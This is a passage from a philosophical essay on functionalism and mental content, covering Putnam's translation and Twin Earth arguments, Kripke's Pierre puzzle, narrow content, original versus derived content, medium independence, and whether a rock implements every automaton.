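Even if the analogy holds, the relation could exist without our being able to recognise it. Putnam replies by asking what would make one candidate relation the right one. We normally judge an account of interpretation by whether it agrees with the practice of good interpreters, and no practice of ours extends to creatures far cleverer than we are. This reply is persuasive if sameness of belief consists in what good interpreters would say. Someone who thinks that creatures have their beliefs whether or not anyone could interpret them has no reason to accept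 it.

The word "survey" also raises a difficulty, because human interpreters don't have every possible theory in their heads before they start. They learn the foreign theory and then judge, and a machine that learns could do the same. A functionalist could try to define the relation by what such a learner would eventually conclude. Putnam's question about correctness would then become a question about which learner to trust, and that seems to be his strongest point.

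### Whether the two speakers believe the same thing

Putnam's argument works only if the Thai and English speakers share a belief. If they don't, their different programs are no more of a problem for functionalism than those of two people who disagree.

In 1950 the logician Alonzo Church gave a reason for thinking that what people believe doesn't belong to any one language. He was criticising Carnap, who had analysed reports of beliefs as statements about sentences. On an analysis of this kind, "Malee believes that a cat is on the mat" means that Malee is disposed to accept some sentence with the same meaning as the English sentence "A cat is on the mat". Church's test is to translate both the report and the analysis into another language, such as Thai. The report becomes a Thai sentence about a cat, while the analysis becomes a Thai sentence that quotes the English one. A Thai speaker who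 knows no English would learn what Malee believes from the translated report, but would learn from the translated analysis only that Malee believes whatever the English words mean, so the report and the analysis differ in meaning.

By Church's test, an English speaker and a Thai speaker who each accept their own language's version of a sentence count as sharing one belief. Putnam uses a similar test against John Searle, who proposed that someone who can't tell elms from other trees thinks of them as the trees that experts call "elms". Putnam objects that, on this proposal, a German would think of them as the trees that experts call *Ulmen*, and it would be a mistake to translate one word as the other.

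But the test assumes that translation preserves meaning, so it can't show that *meew* means cat. It also applies only to accounts of what belief reports mean. A functionalist who says that a belief is in fact a computational state, as lightning is an electric discharge, makes no claim about what the word "belief" means and can accept everything Church says.

Quine denied that there is always a fact about what a translation should preserve. In his best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and writes down "rabbit", but the word might stand for a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or for a part of a rabbit still attached to the rest. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. Questions such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help only if the linguist already knew which words mean "same".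 Quine's conclusion, known as the indeterminacy of translation, was that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, without either being wrong.

*Meew* could likewise mean "stage of a cat". On Quine's view, whether the Thai speaker and the English speaker share a belief depends on the translation manual, and without a manual there is no fact about how many beliefs they have between them. Functionalists might welcome this, since nobody can blame them for failing to define a relation that doesn't exist. However, they would also have to give up the claim that one belief occurs in many kinds of brain, which is much of their case against the identity theory for beliefs.

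Putnam agrees with Quine that there is no test of sameness of meaning outside the practice of interpretation. He reports that Chinese speakers he asked, some of them linguists, were unsure whether their language distinguishes "rabbit" from "rabbithood". But he doesn't conclude that sameness of meaning is an illusion. In practice, interpreters have trouble finding even one translation manual that works, rather than having too many, and they have found one for every human language. Putnam bases talk of "the same meaning" on that success. This is a reasonable reply for everyday purposes, but a functionalist may wonder why an everyday standard should decide a question about the nature of mental states.

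Saul Kripke's example of Pierre raises a different problem, because the translation is beyond dispute. Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about a city called Londres and comes to accept the sentence "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He never realises that this is the city he heard about, so he still accepts "Londres est jolie" even after he comes to accept "London is not pretty".

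As Sider, in *Kripke's puzzle about belief*, sets out the reasoning, it needs only two principles. The disquotation principle is that someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes what it says. According to the translation principle, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation is true in the other. Then:

1. Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*.
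2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre accepts "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre now has contradictory beliefs, although he may be an excellent logician and would not find a mistake however long he thought. If we add that a speaker who understands a sentence and refuses to accept it doesn't believe what it says, we contradict ourselves too. Pierre refuses to accept "London is pretty", so we have to say that he both does and does not believe that London is pretty. Futility Closet's *Twin Cities* (2010) quotes Kripke's verdict that every answer seems "either plainly false or downright contradictory", although no other answers seem possible.

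The puzzle can arise within a single language. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, notes that Kripke's other example, Paderewski, involves no translation. Someone hears of Paderewski the pianist and of Paderewski the Polish statesman, doesn't realise that they are the same man, and accepts, in the same language, both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, adds that Pierre could have got into the same position by visiting London twice.

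*Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* describes one common response, that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. David Lewis, whose functionalism Putnam attacks, instead concludes in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* (1981) that the case refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. That analysis would require believers to know the essences of things, which they don't. Pierre would have to know what makes a city London to have a belief about London itself in the sense the analysis requires. He has only a description of a pretty city he has heard about and another of an ugly city he lives in, and both descriptions could be true if there were two cities.

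If we count Pierre's beliefs by translation, he has a belief and its denial, but if we count them by what they do, he has two beliefs that don't conflict. One might make him save up for a holiday in Londres, while the other makes him complain about his street. The second count explains his behaviour much better, so when a functionalist and a translator count beliefs differently, the functionalist isn't always wrong. We can build the same case from Putnam's own example words. A child who learns *meew* from Siamese cats in Bangkok and "cat" from tabbies in Leeds might think that only one of the two kinds of animal is friendly.

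### Twin Earth and one inner state with two contents

The Thai example has one content and two inner states. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam had already described the converse, one inner state with two contents. The words "this afternoon" in the harbour log were a mild case of the converse.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. The inhabitants speak English and call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁, an Earth speaker of that time, and his Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar₂, have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar₁'s word still refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, because people teach the word by pointing to samples and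 mean it to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the samples, even if it takes later generations to find out what that is. So when the two men think "water is wet", they are thinking about different things.

The two Oscars cannot be physically identical, because human bodies are full of water. Putnam's other examples avoid this difficulty. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that he thinks of each only as a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him there would refer to beeches by "elm". The difference comes from the other speakers, some of whom can tell the trees apart. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. People who buy gold rings likewise rely on jewellers and chemists to know what counts as gold. He suggests that words are more like steamships,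 which need a crew, than hammers, which one person can use.

Philosophers had assumed that knowing what a word means is a psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. If a person could be in the same psychological state whatever the rest of the world were like, the Oscars show that these assumptions can't both be right. In Putnam's phrase, meanings "just ain't in the head". This counts against any functionalism limited to what goes on inside a person, and equally against an identity theory of belief contents, since a person's duplicate has a duplicate brain.

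### Coarser roles

A functionalist can answer the Thai example by describing the speakers in less detail. Both came to their belief by looking at a mat with a cat on it, and both will look before they sit down. Lewis's general method for finding such roles was to collect the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. They have the form that someone in certain mental states who receives a certain stimulus will tend to go into certain other states and behave in a certain way. Beliefs are then whatever states fit the platitudes.

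Putnam replies that the platitudes are too local. A future people might live where snow hardly ever falls and believe, on the basis of a calculation in quantum mechanics, that snow is white. Seeing something white on the ground would not be enough to convince most of them. They would share our belief, but our platitudes about how people acquire it wouldn't apply to them. Putnam also objects to Lewis's assumption that, in each person, a single physical state fills the role of each belief. He admits that he once made the same assumption, which he now calls "folk science".

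Describing roles more coarsely can't be the whole answer. Putnam's belief that there is an elm in the garden and his belief that there is a beech there have the same role, apart from the words he would use. A description coarse enough to count the Thai villager and the English speaker as sharing a belief might well count these two beliefs as one, even though they are different and one may be true while the other is false.

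A functionalist could instead accept that the two speakers don't strictly share a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "psychofunctionalists", who define mental states by their roles in scientific psychology rather than in common sense. Many of them accept that only creatures with similar psychologies have the same mental states. On this view, the villager's belief is similar enough to the English speaker's for most purposes. Putnam would object that we call the beliefs the same, not similar. But people often say "the same" when they mean the same for present purposes, as with "after noon" and "this afternoon" in the harbour.

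### Roles that extend into society and surroundings

If elm experts and samples of water help to settle what people believe, a functionalist can include them in the system. Putnam calls this idea sociofunctionalism and credits it to an unpublished lecture by the philosopher Richard Boyd. Sociofunctionalists treat a whole society and its surroundings, rather than each person, as a computer, and look for the roles that states play in this larger system. This deals well with the cases in the last two sections. Putnam's "elm" is connected, through other speakers, to foresters who can recognise elms, and his "beech" to foresters who can recognise beeches. The two Oscars' states have different roles because one belongs to a system that contains H₂O and the other to one that contains XYZ.

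Putnam accepts that this answers the objection from Twin Earth, but replies that it doesn't solve the problem raised by the Thai example. However much of the world one includes, someone still has to decide which differences between the Thai system and the English one don't matter, and larger systems differ in more ways.

Putnam also draws on his general philosophy to object to the sociofunctionalists' assumption that the system contains a fixed stock of objects for people to refer to. He thinks a count of objects is right only relative to a way of using the word "object", and that people keep inventing new ways. Suppose a room contains a chair, a table, a lamp, a notebook and a pen. One person will say that it contains five objects. Another will include the two people who are counting and say seven, while a logician who counts every collection of particles as an object will get an astronomical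 number. This objection would persuade few functionalists, since they can pick one way of counting and use it to state their theory.

Wide roles also raise a problem that may trouble functionalists more. Functionalists wanted to explain how beliefs cause behaviour, and the two Oscars behave alike. When each believes that there is water in the glass, each picks it up and drinks. Any difference between their beliefs does not explain their arm movements, which seem to depend on what the two men have in common.

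### Narrow content

The Oscars share what philosophers call narrow content, the part of content fixed by what is inside the head. Broad content also depends on the surroundings. A functionalist who makes this distinction can leave broad content to a theory of reference and claim only that functional role determines narrow content. Jerry Fodor and Ned Block both took this approach, and Putnam discusses several versions of it.

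In his earlier work, Fodor argues that people think in an inborn inner language, so the French *orme* and the English "elm" are two codes for one inner formula. Putnam answers that the formula is only another symbol. Any question about what "elm" means also applies to the formula, and translating one into the other doesn't answer it.

Fodor then suggested that words of the inner language are tied to perceptual prototypes, the patterns by which we recognise things. Putnam replies with the example of the Thai villager, whose prototype of a *meew* is the English speaker's prototype of a Siamese cat, even though the right translation is "cat". Some words have prototypes that matter little to what they mean. People might recognise a witch as an ugly old woman with warts, but the word is about magical powers. Other words, such as "zeitgeist", have no prototype, yet people still have beliefs about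 the zeitgeist.

By 1987 Fodor had made a third proposal, that narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense, from a speaker's surroundings to what a word refers to. Both Oscars would have the same function for "water", which would give H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam says that he doesn't understand how such a function could be in a speaker's head. One could answer that the head only needs to contain something that fixes the function, as a calculator's circuits fix the result of every sum without containing a list of sums. The functionalist would still have to say what that something is.

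Block's answer is conceptual role. A word's conceptual role consists of the rules that lead from experience to the word, from sentences containing it to other sentences, and from sentences to action. One can state these rules without saying what the word refers to. Putnam objects that conceptual roles change far more than meanings do. The ancient Greeks thought that *hydor* was an element and that other liquids owed their liquidity to it. Almost nobody now believes this about water, but we translate *hydor* as "water" without hesitation.

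Block can say that only the central parts of the role count. For "king", the belief that a king is a male hereditary ruler matters more than beliefs about palaces. But then he needs a way to identify the central parts without appealing to meaning. Block replies that any theory of meaning will face this problem, and Putnam answers that conceptual role was supposed to solve it. Block also recommends replacing "same" and "different" meanings with degrees of similarity along several dimensions. Putnam thinks that if words we treat as having the same meaning don't even turn out to be similar, the theory is no longer about meaning.

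In each case Putnam tests narrow content by asking whether it is what a good translation preserves, and he is right that it isn't. But the case of Pierre gives us reason to doubt that this is the only test that matters. We can better predict which animal the Thai villager will point to when asked for a typical *meew* from the villager's prototype than from the translation "cat". Functionalists who want to define the ordinary phrase "believes that a cat is on the mat" still have to answer Putnam, but those who want to describe the states that explain what people do can agree with him about translation without giving up their project.

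Later writers have not settled the matter. Shagrir's *The rise and fall of computational functionalism* (2005) reports growing dissatisfaction with computational functionalism and holds Putnam, its founder, largely responsible for its demise. The Stanford Encyclopedia still treats conceptual role as a possible account of belief. In the version it describes, a belief is a state whose links with other beliefs and desires mirror the logical and practical links between the corresponding propositions. Two questions it leaves open are whether personal quirks of reasoning would make for different beliefs and how to handle cases like Twin Earth.

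### Beliefs and pains

Putnam's 1967 hypothesis was about pain, and very little of his later argument about belief applies to it. An interpreter has to decide whether the Thai speaker's and the English speaker's words for a toothache mean the same, but neither speaker needs a word, or a theory of teeth, to have one. Pain doesn't depend on a division of linguistic labour either. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms because someone else knows the difference, but having a toothache doesn't depend on whether a dentist can classify it. Nor does a headache seem to become a different sensation if the local lakes contain XYZ instead of H2O.

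Experiences and beliefs aren't perfectly separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses them separately but reports growing agreement that experiences have contents too. A pain in the foot, for example, may represent damage to the foot. But an infant or a dog can have that pain, so its content can hardly depend on a network of beliefs like the one that surrounds "momentum".

The usual functional definition of pain raises a more serious complication, because it mentions the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. Lewis's method defines pains, beliefs and desires together, so if beliefs can't be defined this way, a definition of pain that relies on them fails too. Putnam's own early account is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies on damage signals and preferences, not beliefs. Preferences may raise some of the same questions, but seeing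 that an animal would rather not have its paw in the fire takes much less interpretation.

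## Whether carrying a content is the same as having it

The Thai villager and the English speaker both believe something about a cat, but a sheet of paper with the Thai sentence on it has no beliefs. In the harbour chain, the report passes through people who can have beliefs (a lookout, two clerks and a harbourmaster) and through things that can't (flags, ink and sound). Anyone who uses the chain as a model of the mind assumes that thoughts are related to neural states in the way the report is related to the flags, which would make having a content just one way of carrying it.

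### Expressing a content and realising a belief

Suppose the harbourmaster already knows that a three-masted ship fits only in the north berth, and that a coal barge is lying there. When he reads that such a ship arrives this afternoon, he concludes that the barge must move and sends someone to move it. Now suppose that all three facts are written in the log-book. No fourth sentence saying that the barge must move will ever appear on the page as a result. The ink expresses the content that the ship is coming, but nothing in the book does what the belief does in the harbourmaster. Functionalists would therefore say that the ink does not realise a belief, whereas something in his brain does.

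Carrying a content differs most clearly from having it when the medium changes. Recoding the clerk's note in Morse keeps its content but changes almost everything about the carrier's causes and effects. The ink came from a pen and will still be there tomorrow, while the sound came from a key and is gone in seconds. A code is useful because such differences don't affect the content. But functionalists say that a silicon creature shares the harbourmaster's belief only if its state has the same sort of causes and effects as his. On their view, a change from neurons to silicon would therefore have to preserve causes and effects that are lost in the change from ink to Morse.

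A functionalist could answer that the note and the Morse share a role, because both lead the harbourmaster to clear a berth. But they do so only because someone understands them, as the mother does in Pinker's telephone call.

Pinker's comparison with programs works better here. An electronic log could store arrivals and berths, calculate that the barge is in the way, and signal a tug to move it. Like the belief, its record of the ship combines with other records and guides action, though in far fewer ways. Perhaps the difference between carrying a content and having it is one of role, as functionalists would expect. A critic will answer that the record is about a ship only because the programmers decided it should be, so in this respect it is no different from the ink.

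### Derived and original content

The critic is saying that the record's content is derived, like that of ink or flags. A belief has original content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpreting it. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, draws the same distinction, using the terms "inherited" and "autonomous" meaning. To understand the words on a page, a reader has to translate them into the brain's own symbols, but at least some of those symbols need no such translation. If they all did, the brain would need an inner reader, whose symbols would need another reader, and so on without end.

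Flags and ink therefore can't serve as a model of a mind, because they leave out what needs explaining. This is a serious objection to arguing from the harbour to the brain. It doesn't show that only brains can have original content, though, and physicalists still have to explain what, other than an interpreter, gives the harbourmaster's neural activity its content. According to Block, Searle thinks a theory of meaning can say only that original content comes from the causal powers of the brain, and that a machine with equivalent powers would have it too. Unless Searle says which powers these are, nobody can use his view to tell whether a given machine has them.

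### Content without an interpreter

Fred Dretske started from information as correlation, the sense in which tree rings carry information. A car's fuel gauge shows why correlation isn't enough to determine content. The needle's position correlates with the fuel in the tank, but also with the current in the wire behind the dial. If the gauge sticks at "full" while the tank runs dry, we say it is wrong about the fuel, not right about something else. It is wrong because its function is to show the fuel level, and its content is derived because people gave it that function when they built it.

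Dretske proposed that learning can give a brain state a function without anyone choosing it. Suppose a state in a gull's brain tends to occur when a trawler enters the harbour. Each time the gull flies to the quay in that state, it finds scraps of fish, which strengthens the link between the state and the flight. The state now causes the flight because it occurred when trawlers arrived in the past, so it has the function of indicating trawlers. If a ferry triggers the state, the gull has made a mistake, whether or not anyone notices.

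Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the organism that uses the sign. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have long argued about whether the state that triggers its tongue is about flies, food or dark specks. For Millikan, the answer depends on what must be present for the snapping to do the job that natural selection preserved it for. Snapping at a speck feeds the frog only if the speck is food, so the state can be about food even if many of the specks that trigger it are not.

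On both theories, content depends on the past, so if a molecule-for-molecule copy of the harbourmaster came together by chance, it would at first have no beliefs, because neither learning nor selection would have given any of its states a function. Many people find this hard to accept. Anyone who does accept it has to give up the equivalence thesis for beliefs, since two brains could be in exactly the same state while only one had the belief. But these theories don't support dualism either, because each belief can still be a brain event, just as each banknote is a piece of paper although its history makes it money.

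Block relies on what a symbol does now. Imagine that the brain contains a symbol, →, in the formula "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if ... then" because of how the formula interacts with others:

- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat".
- Together with the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

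These interactions happen without anyone reading the formula, and they make up the symbol's conceptual role. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which leaves out their other effects, such as amusing penguins. In the same way, a conceptual role can leave out how fast someone reasons, since speed need not affect what their symbols mean. To deal with cases like the two Oscars, Block adds a second factor that connects symbols with things in the world.

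Block's theory fits the case of the log-book best. The harbourmaster's three beliefs interact, unlike the three sentences on the page, and this is much of the difference between him and the page. The theory also explains why an exact recoding can't turn carrying a content into having it, since a new code changes the signs without making them interact. However, as Putnam pointed out, Block has yet to explain which interactions matter to meaning.

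### One neural state with two contents

Dretske, Millikan and Block all hope to find content in the brain without bringing in anyone who looks at it. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that this can't succeed for the representations that neuroscientists describe. Neuroscientists increasingly look for these in the joint activity of many neurons, and such activity can carry several contents at once. In a schematic example, the firing rates of two neurons, n₁ and n₂, depend on two features of the world, X and Y:

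n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

If X is 6 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at rates n₁ = 4 and n₂ = 2. The first rate alone doesn't determine X, because n₁ would also be 4 if X were 8 and Y were 0. But the two rates together determine both features, because X = n₁ + n₂ and Y = n₁ − n₂.

Their main example from real brains is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction or the main colour. Most neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of factors. But the activity of the whole population varied along one dimension with motion and along another with colour, so the same neural state represented both.

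Hacohen and Vishne then argue that representing is exclusive, like legal marriage in most countries and unlike friendship. If a neuron's rapid firing represents red, rapid firing at anything else is an error, so a state that represents red represents only red. One state can represent both motion and colour only relative to different things, just as someone might have one spouse under one country's law and another under a second country's. There may be two natural functions to which the contents are relative, but it is researchers who single one out, by taking an interest in motion or in colour. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the content depends partly on the researchers and so is not original.

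The marriage example seems to support their opponents. A person with two spouses under two legal systems is married to each under the relevant law, whether or not anyone thinks about one country while ignoring the other. It follows that the content is relative to a function, not that it depends on anyone's interests. The monkeys' brains also had to separate motion from colour to do the task, though the feature they were supposed to ignore still slightly affected their answers. The lookout's hoist is similar. It carries three contents on three flags, and one clerk could use only the nationality flag while another used only the arrival flag.

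Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the harbourmaster's belief depends on an observer. Hacohen and Vishne limit their conclusion to what neuroscientists call representations, and they don't deny that mental representations have original content. But the argument should make one cautious about inferring that neural activity has a certain content for the animal because a researcher can read that content off it.

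### Two senses of medium independence

Computation may seem to avoid these difficulties, because we can describe what a program does without mentioning what its states are about. Philosophers often call computation medium-independent, and Williams distinguishes two meanings of the term. In Haugeland's sense, which covers chess played with helicopters, we start with a formal description, such as a machine table, and find that many kinds of physical system fit it. In the other sense, we start with a particular physical mechanism and leave some details out of its description. For example, nerve impulses work in much the same way across sensory systems and species, so we can describe the timing of a sequence of impulses while omitting most facts about the cells.

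Williams connects each sense with a different question. Haugeland's concerns when a physical system implements a given formal description, and the second concerns what makes something a computer at all. Gualtiero Piccinini uses the second sense to define a computer as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent vehicles" according to a rule. A vehicle is roughly what this report calls a carrier, except that it need not have any content. Such a rule for on-off switches, for instance, mentions only which are on and which are off. Piccinini thinks neural computation works on the rate and timing of impulses, which one can describe without saying what produces them.

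In *Why Computation is Medium Independent*, Anderson and Piccinini distinguish medium independence from multiple realisability. Passenger vehicles are multiply realisable, since buses and boats carry people by different mechanisms, but they are not medium independent, since they all have to work on the same medium, people. Morse code can use any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. On this definition, medium independence is the stronger property, and functionalists may not need it. To refute the claim that a mental state is identical to the same physical state in every creature, they need only show that one mental state has several kinds of physical realiser, even if each kind works on only one medium, as a bus does.

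In a comment on the same post, the philosopher Zoe Drayson objected that vehicles can't be parts of a mechanism if they are abstract, or medium-independent if they are concrete. Piccinini answered that a vehicle is a concrete aspect of a system, and that different implementations share this aspect. Identity theorists should welcome this answer, because they can say that the shared aspect, such as a pattern in time, is the physical kind they have been looking for.

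### Maley's analogue computers

Corey Maley's counterexample is the differential analyser, a machine that solves equations by turning and shifting its parts. One of its basic components is a wheel that rests on its edge on a flat disc. Suppose the wheel has a radius of 1 cm. If it touches the disc 3 cm from the centre, one turn of the disc rolls it round three times, and at 6 cm one turn rolls it round six times. If y is the distance in centimetres and x is the number of turns of the disc, the wheel's total number of turns is

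∫ y dx.

The machine calculates this integral because the distance from the centre grows in proportion to the number it stands for. In a digital computer, the sign for 6 need not be twice as large as the sign for 3. Williams reports that Maley argues that whether a part of the analyser can represent a variable depends on features such as its size, shape and location, so a description without these features would not capture the representation. Maley also thinks that brains are probably analogue computers, in which case neural computation would not be medium-independent in Piccinini's sense either.

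Anderson and Piccinini reply that machines can carry out analogue integration in more than one medium. An electronic circuit, for example, can do it by letting a current build up charge in a capacitor. This seems right, and it suggests a compromise. Analogue computation requires a physical magnitude that varies with the number it represents. This rules out flags and letters, but allows distance, voltage and other magnitudes. If thinking is analogue, it is closer to billiards than to chess in how much it depends on its material, though it might still be possible in more than one.

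Maley (2023) argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that Piccinini's definition fails on either of two readings. On one, too many things count as computers, and on the other, natural computations such as those in brains can't count. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a related tension. The definition ignores the physical make-up of the vehicles, but the kind of functions that selection produces are sensitive to it, so perhaps nothing has the function of computing as such.

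Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, argues from energy use. A digital computer leaves most of its physical properties unused and needs further resources to run the fans that cool it. Brains have to use energy sparingly, so we should expect them to exploit whatever physical properties neurons have. Anderson and Piccinini accept that brains are efficient, but reply that this concerns how the brain implements its computations, and that any implementation depends on its medium. Another system could carry out the same computations less efficiently. Their reply is sound if neuroscientists can say what the brain computes without mentioning its chemistry. Chirimuuta doubts that they can, and thinks Piccinini overemphasizes impulses at the expense of chemical signals.

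### Searle on computation and observers

Searle raises a problem for computation, whether digital or analogue. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Textbooks, however, define a computer by 0s and 1s, and anything can be a 0 or a 1 if someone treats it as one. Searle concludes that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running any program that a brain runs.

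Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include a smaller example in their survey of objections to consciousness in digital computers. It is an electronic device with two inputs:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

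A device outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the device is an AND gate, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts stands for 1 and 5 volts for 0, the same device is an OR gate, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate depends on how its users read the voltages.

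This partly supports Searle. But no consistent reading of the voltages makes the device output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, as a parity check on two switches requires. So users can choose how to describe the device, but only from the descriptions its physics allows.

Some cognitive scientists try to remove the user by breaking a task into simpler ones. A computer multiplies 6 by 8 by repeated addition, adds by manipulating binary digits, and manipulates the digits by flipping switches, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to interpret the switch positions as 0s and 1s. A computer's owner does this, but a brain has no owner who reads it. The inner reader is therefore still needed, for there to be symbols at all as well as for them to have meaning.

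### A rock as a two-state machine

Putnam proved something like Searle's claim about the wall in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, like the parity checker. Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs, and his example alternates between two states, A and B. The parity checker also alternates between two states when it receives only 1s.

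Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering a rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ cover all the exact states the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on up to s₇.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
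| Machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can group the rock's seven states into two broader ones, *a* (s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇) and *b* (s₂, s₄ or s₆). If we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, the rock goes through *abababa* while the machine goes through ABABABA, so the rock seems to implement the machine. A different grouping of the same seven states would match a different machine, and a longer period would match a longer run.

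If this is enough for implementation, everything has every functional organisation. A theory on which the right organisation is enough for a mind would then imply that the rock has every possible mind. One could object that *a* and *b* are arbitrary lists and not real states. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. Functionalists also have reason to be careful with it, since they want to count very different physical states as the same mental state, such as hunger.

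### What else the rock would have had to do

Chalmers objects that the pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. A rule such as "A leads to B" means that the system would go into B whenever it was in A. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state on neither list. Many machines also have states that they don't enter on a particular run. If C is such a state and the table includes a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have a state corresponding to C that would lead to one corresponding to D. Putnam's construction doesn't provide this.

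These objections are fairly easy to meet. Someone can attach to the rock a watch that runs reliably in any weather and a dial that stays wherever it is set, then group the combined states by the time on the watch and the dial setting. With the dial at 1, the passing minutes stand for A, B, A and so on, while with the dial at 2 they start from C. Every rule in the table now holds reliably, including the rules for states that never occur. Chalmers therefore concedes that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. He thinks this shows how little such automata can do, because each state has only one possible successor. A mind must be able to proceed differently when different things happen.

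Adding inputs makes a large difference, because the pairing matches the parity checker for one sequence of inputs and fails for others. If the checker had received a 0 instead of a 1, it would have stayed in B from 12:03 to 12:04. The rock, with or without its watch, would still have moved on to s₅, which the pairing counts as A.

For machines with inputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that anything with the right output for each input also has the right internal organisation. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, since only behaviour would matter. Chalmers tests this claim with two machines that always output 0. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether its input is prime before outputting 0. Surely the first doesn't implement the second. Yet if the first also has a dial and records all its inputs, we can group its states so that it satisfies every rule in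 the second machine's table.

Chalmers concludes that a simple list of states is the wrong way to describe a mind, and proposes using automata whose states have parts, as the state of a row of eight switches consists of eight separate settings. To implement such an automaton, a system needs a distinct physical region for each part. The regions must also affect one another as the automaton's rules require for every combination of settings, including those that never occur.

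Only an enormous system could now meet the conditions by trickery. Each of its parts would have to keep a record of the whole previous state. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude even this system but doesn't yet. He also thinks that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move data around as they run.

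This reply deals with the rock, but it makes it harder for functionalists to say that different systems share an organisation. The systems must now match part by part, and the more parts the description includes, the fewer materials and arrangements will fit it. Chalmers also says he has done only the easier half of the work. Even if it is an objective fact which automata a system implements, someone still has to show that implementing one of them produces a mind.

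### What the replies leave standing

Searle had expected stricter definitions and thought them irrelevant. He accepts that someone might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor. But he compares this to finding a rock shaped like a chair, which is a chair only if someone uses it as one. He also denies that a shared pattern explains how something works. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but that doesn't mean typewriters work by running word processors.

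Chalmers answers that most systems implement several automata and that observers choose which one to talk about, but that each description is objectively true or false. That answer is convincing for patterns of cause and effect. If Searle prefers to keep the word "computation" for patterns that someone uses, functionalists can speak of causal organisation instead and lose little. But as the night porter's relay showed, causal organisation doesn't settle what a machine's states are about. Any original content they have must come from something else, such as the history that Millikan describes or the links with the world that Block adds.

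Another dispute is whether to rely on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open system goes through the same series of states as a given automaton does on one particular run. Campero and colleagues explain that this matters if consciousness depends only on what a system actually does. For this assumption, they cite the argument that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by changing what idle neurons would have done in other circumstances. Others reject the assumption, and Campero and colleagues don't take a side.

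Chalmers's condition is easy to accept for beliefs. Part of believing that the ship arrives this afternoon is that the harbourmaster would look surprised if the quay were empty at midnight, and would cancel the berth if he heard that the ship had sunk. A film of him clearing the berth shows the same movements, but the film would not change in response to such news. It is less obvious that what he would have done in other circumstances makes any difference to how his toothache feels now.

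## What brain studies show about one content in many neural patterns

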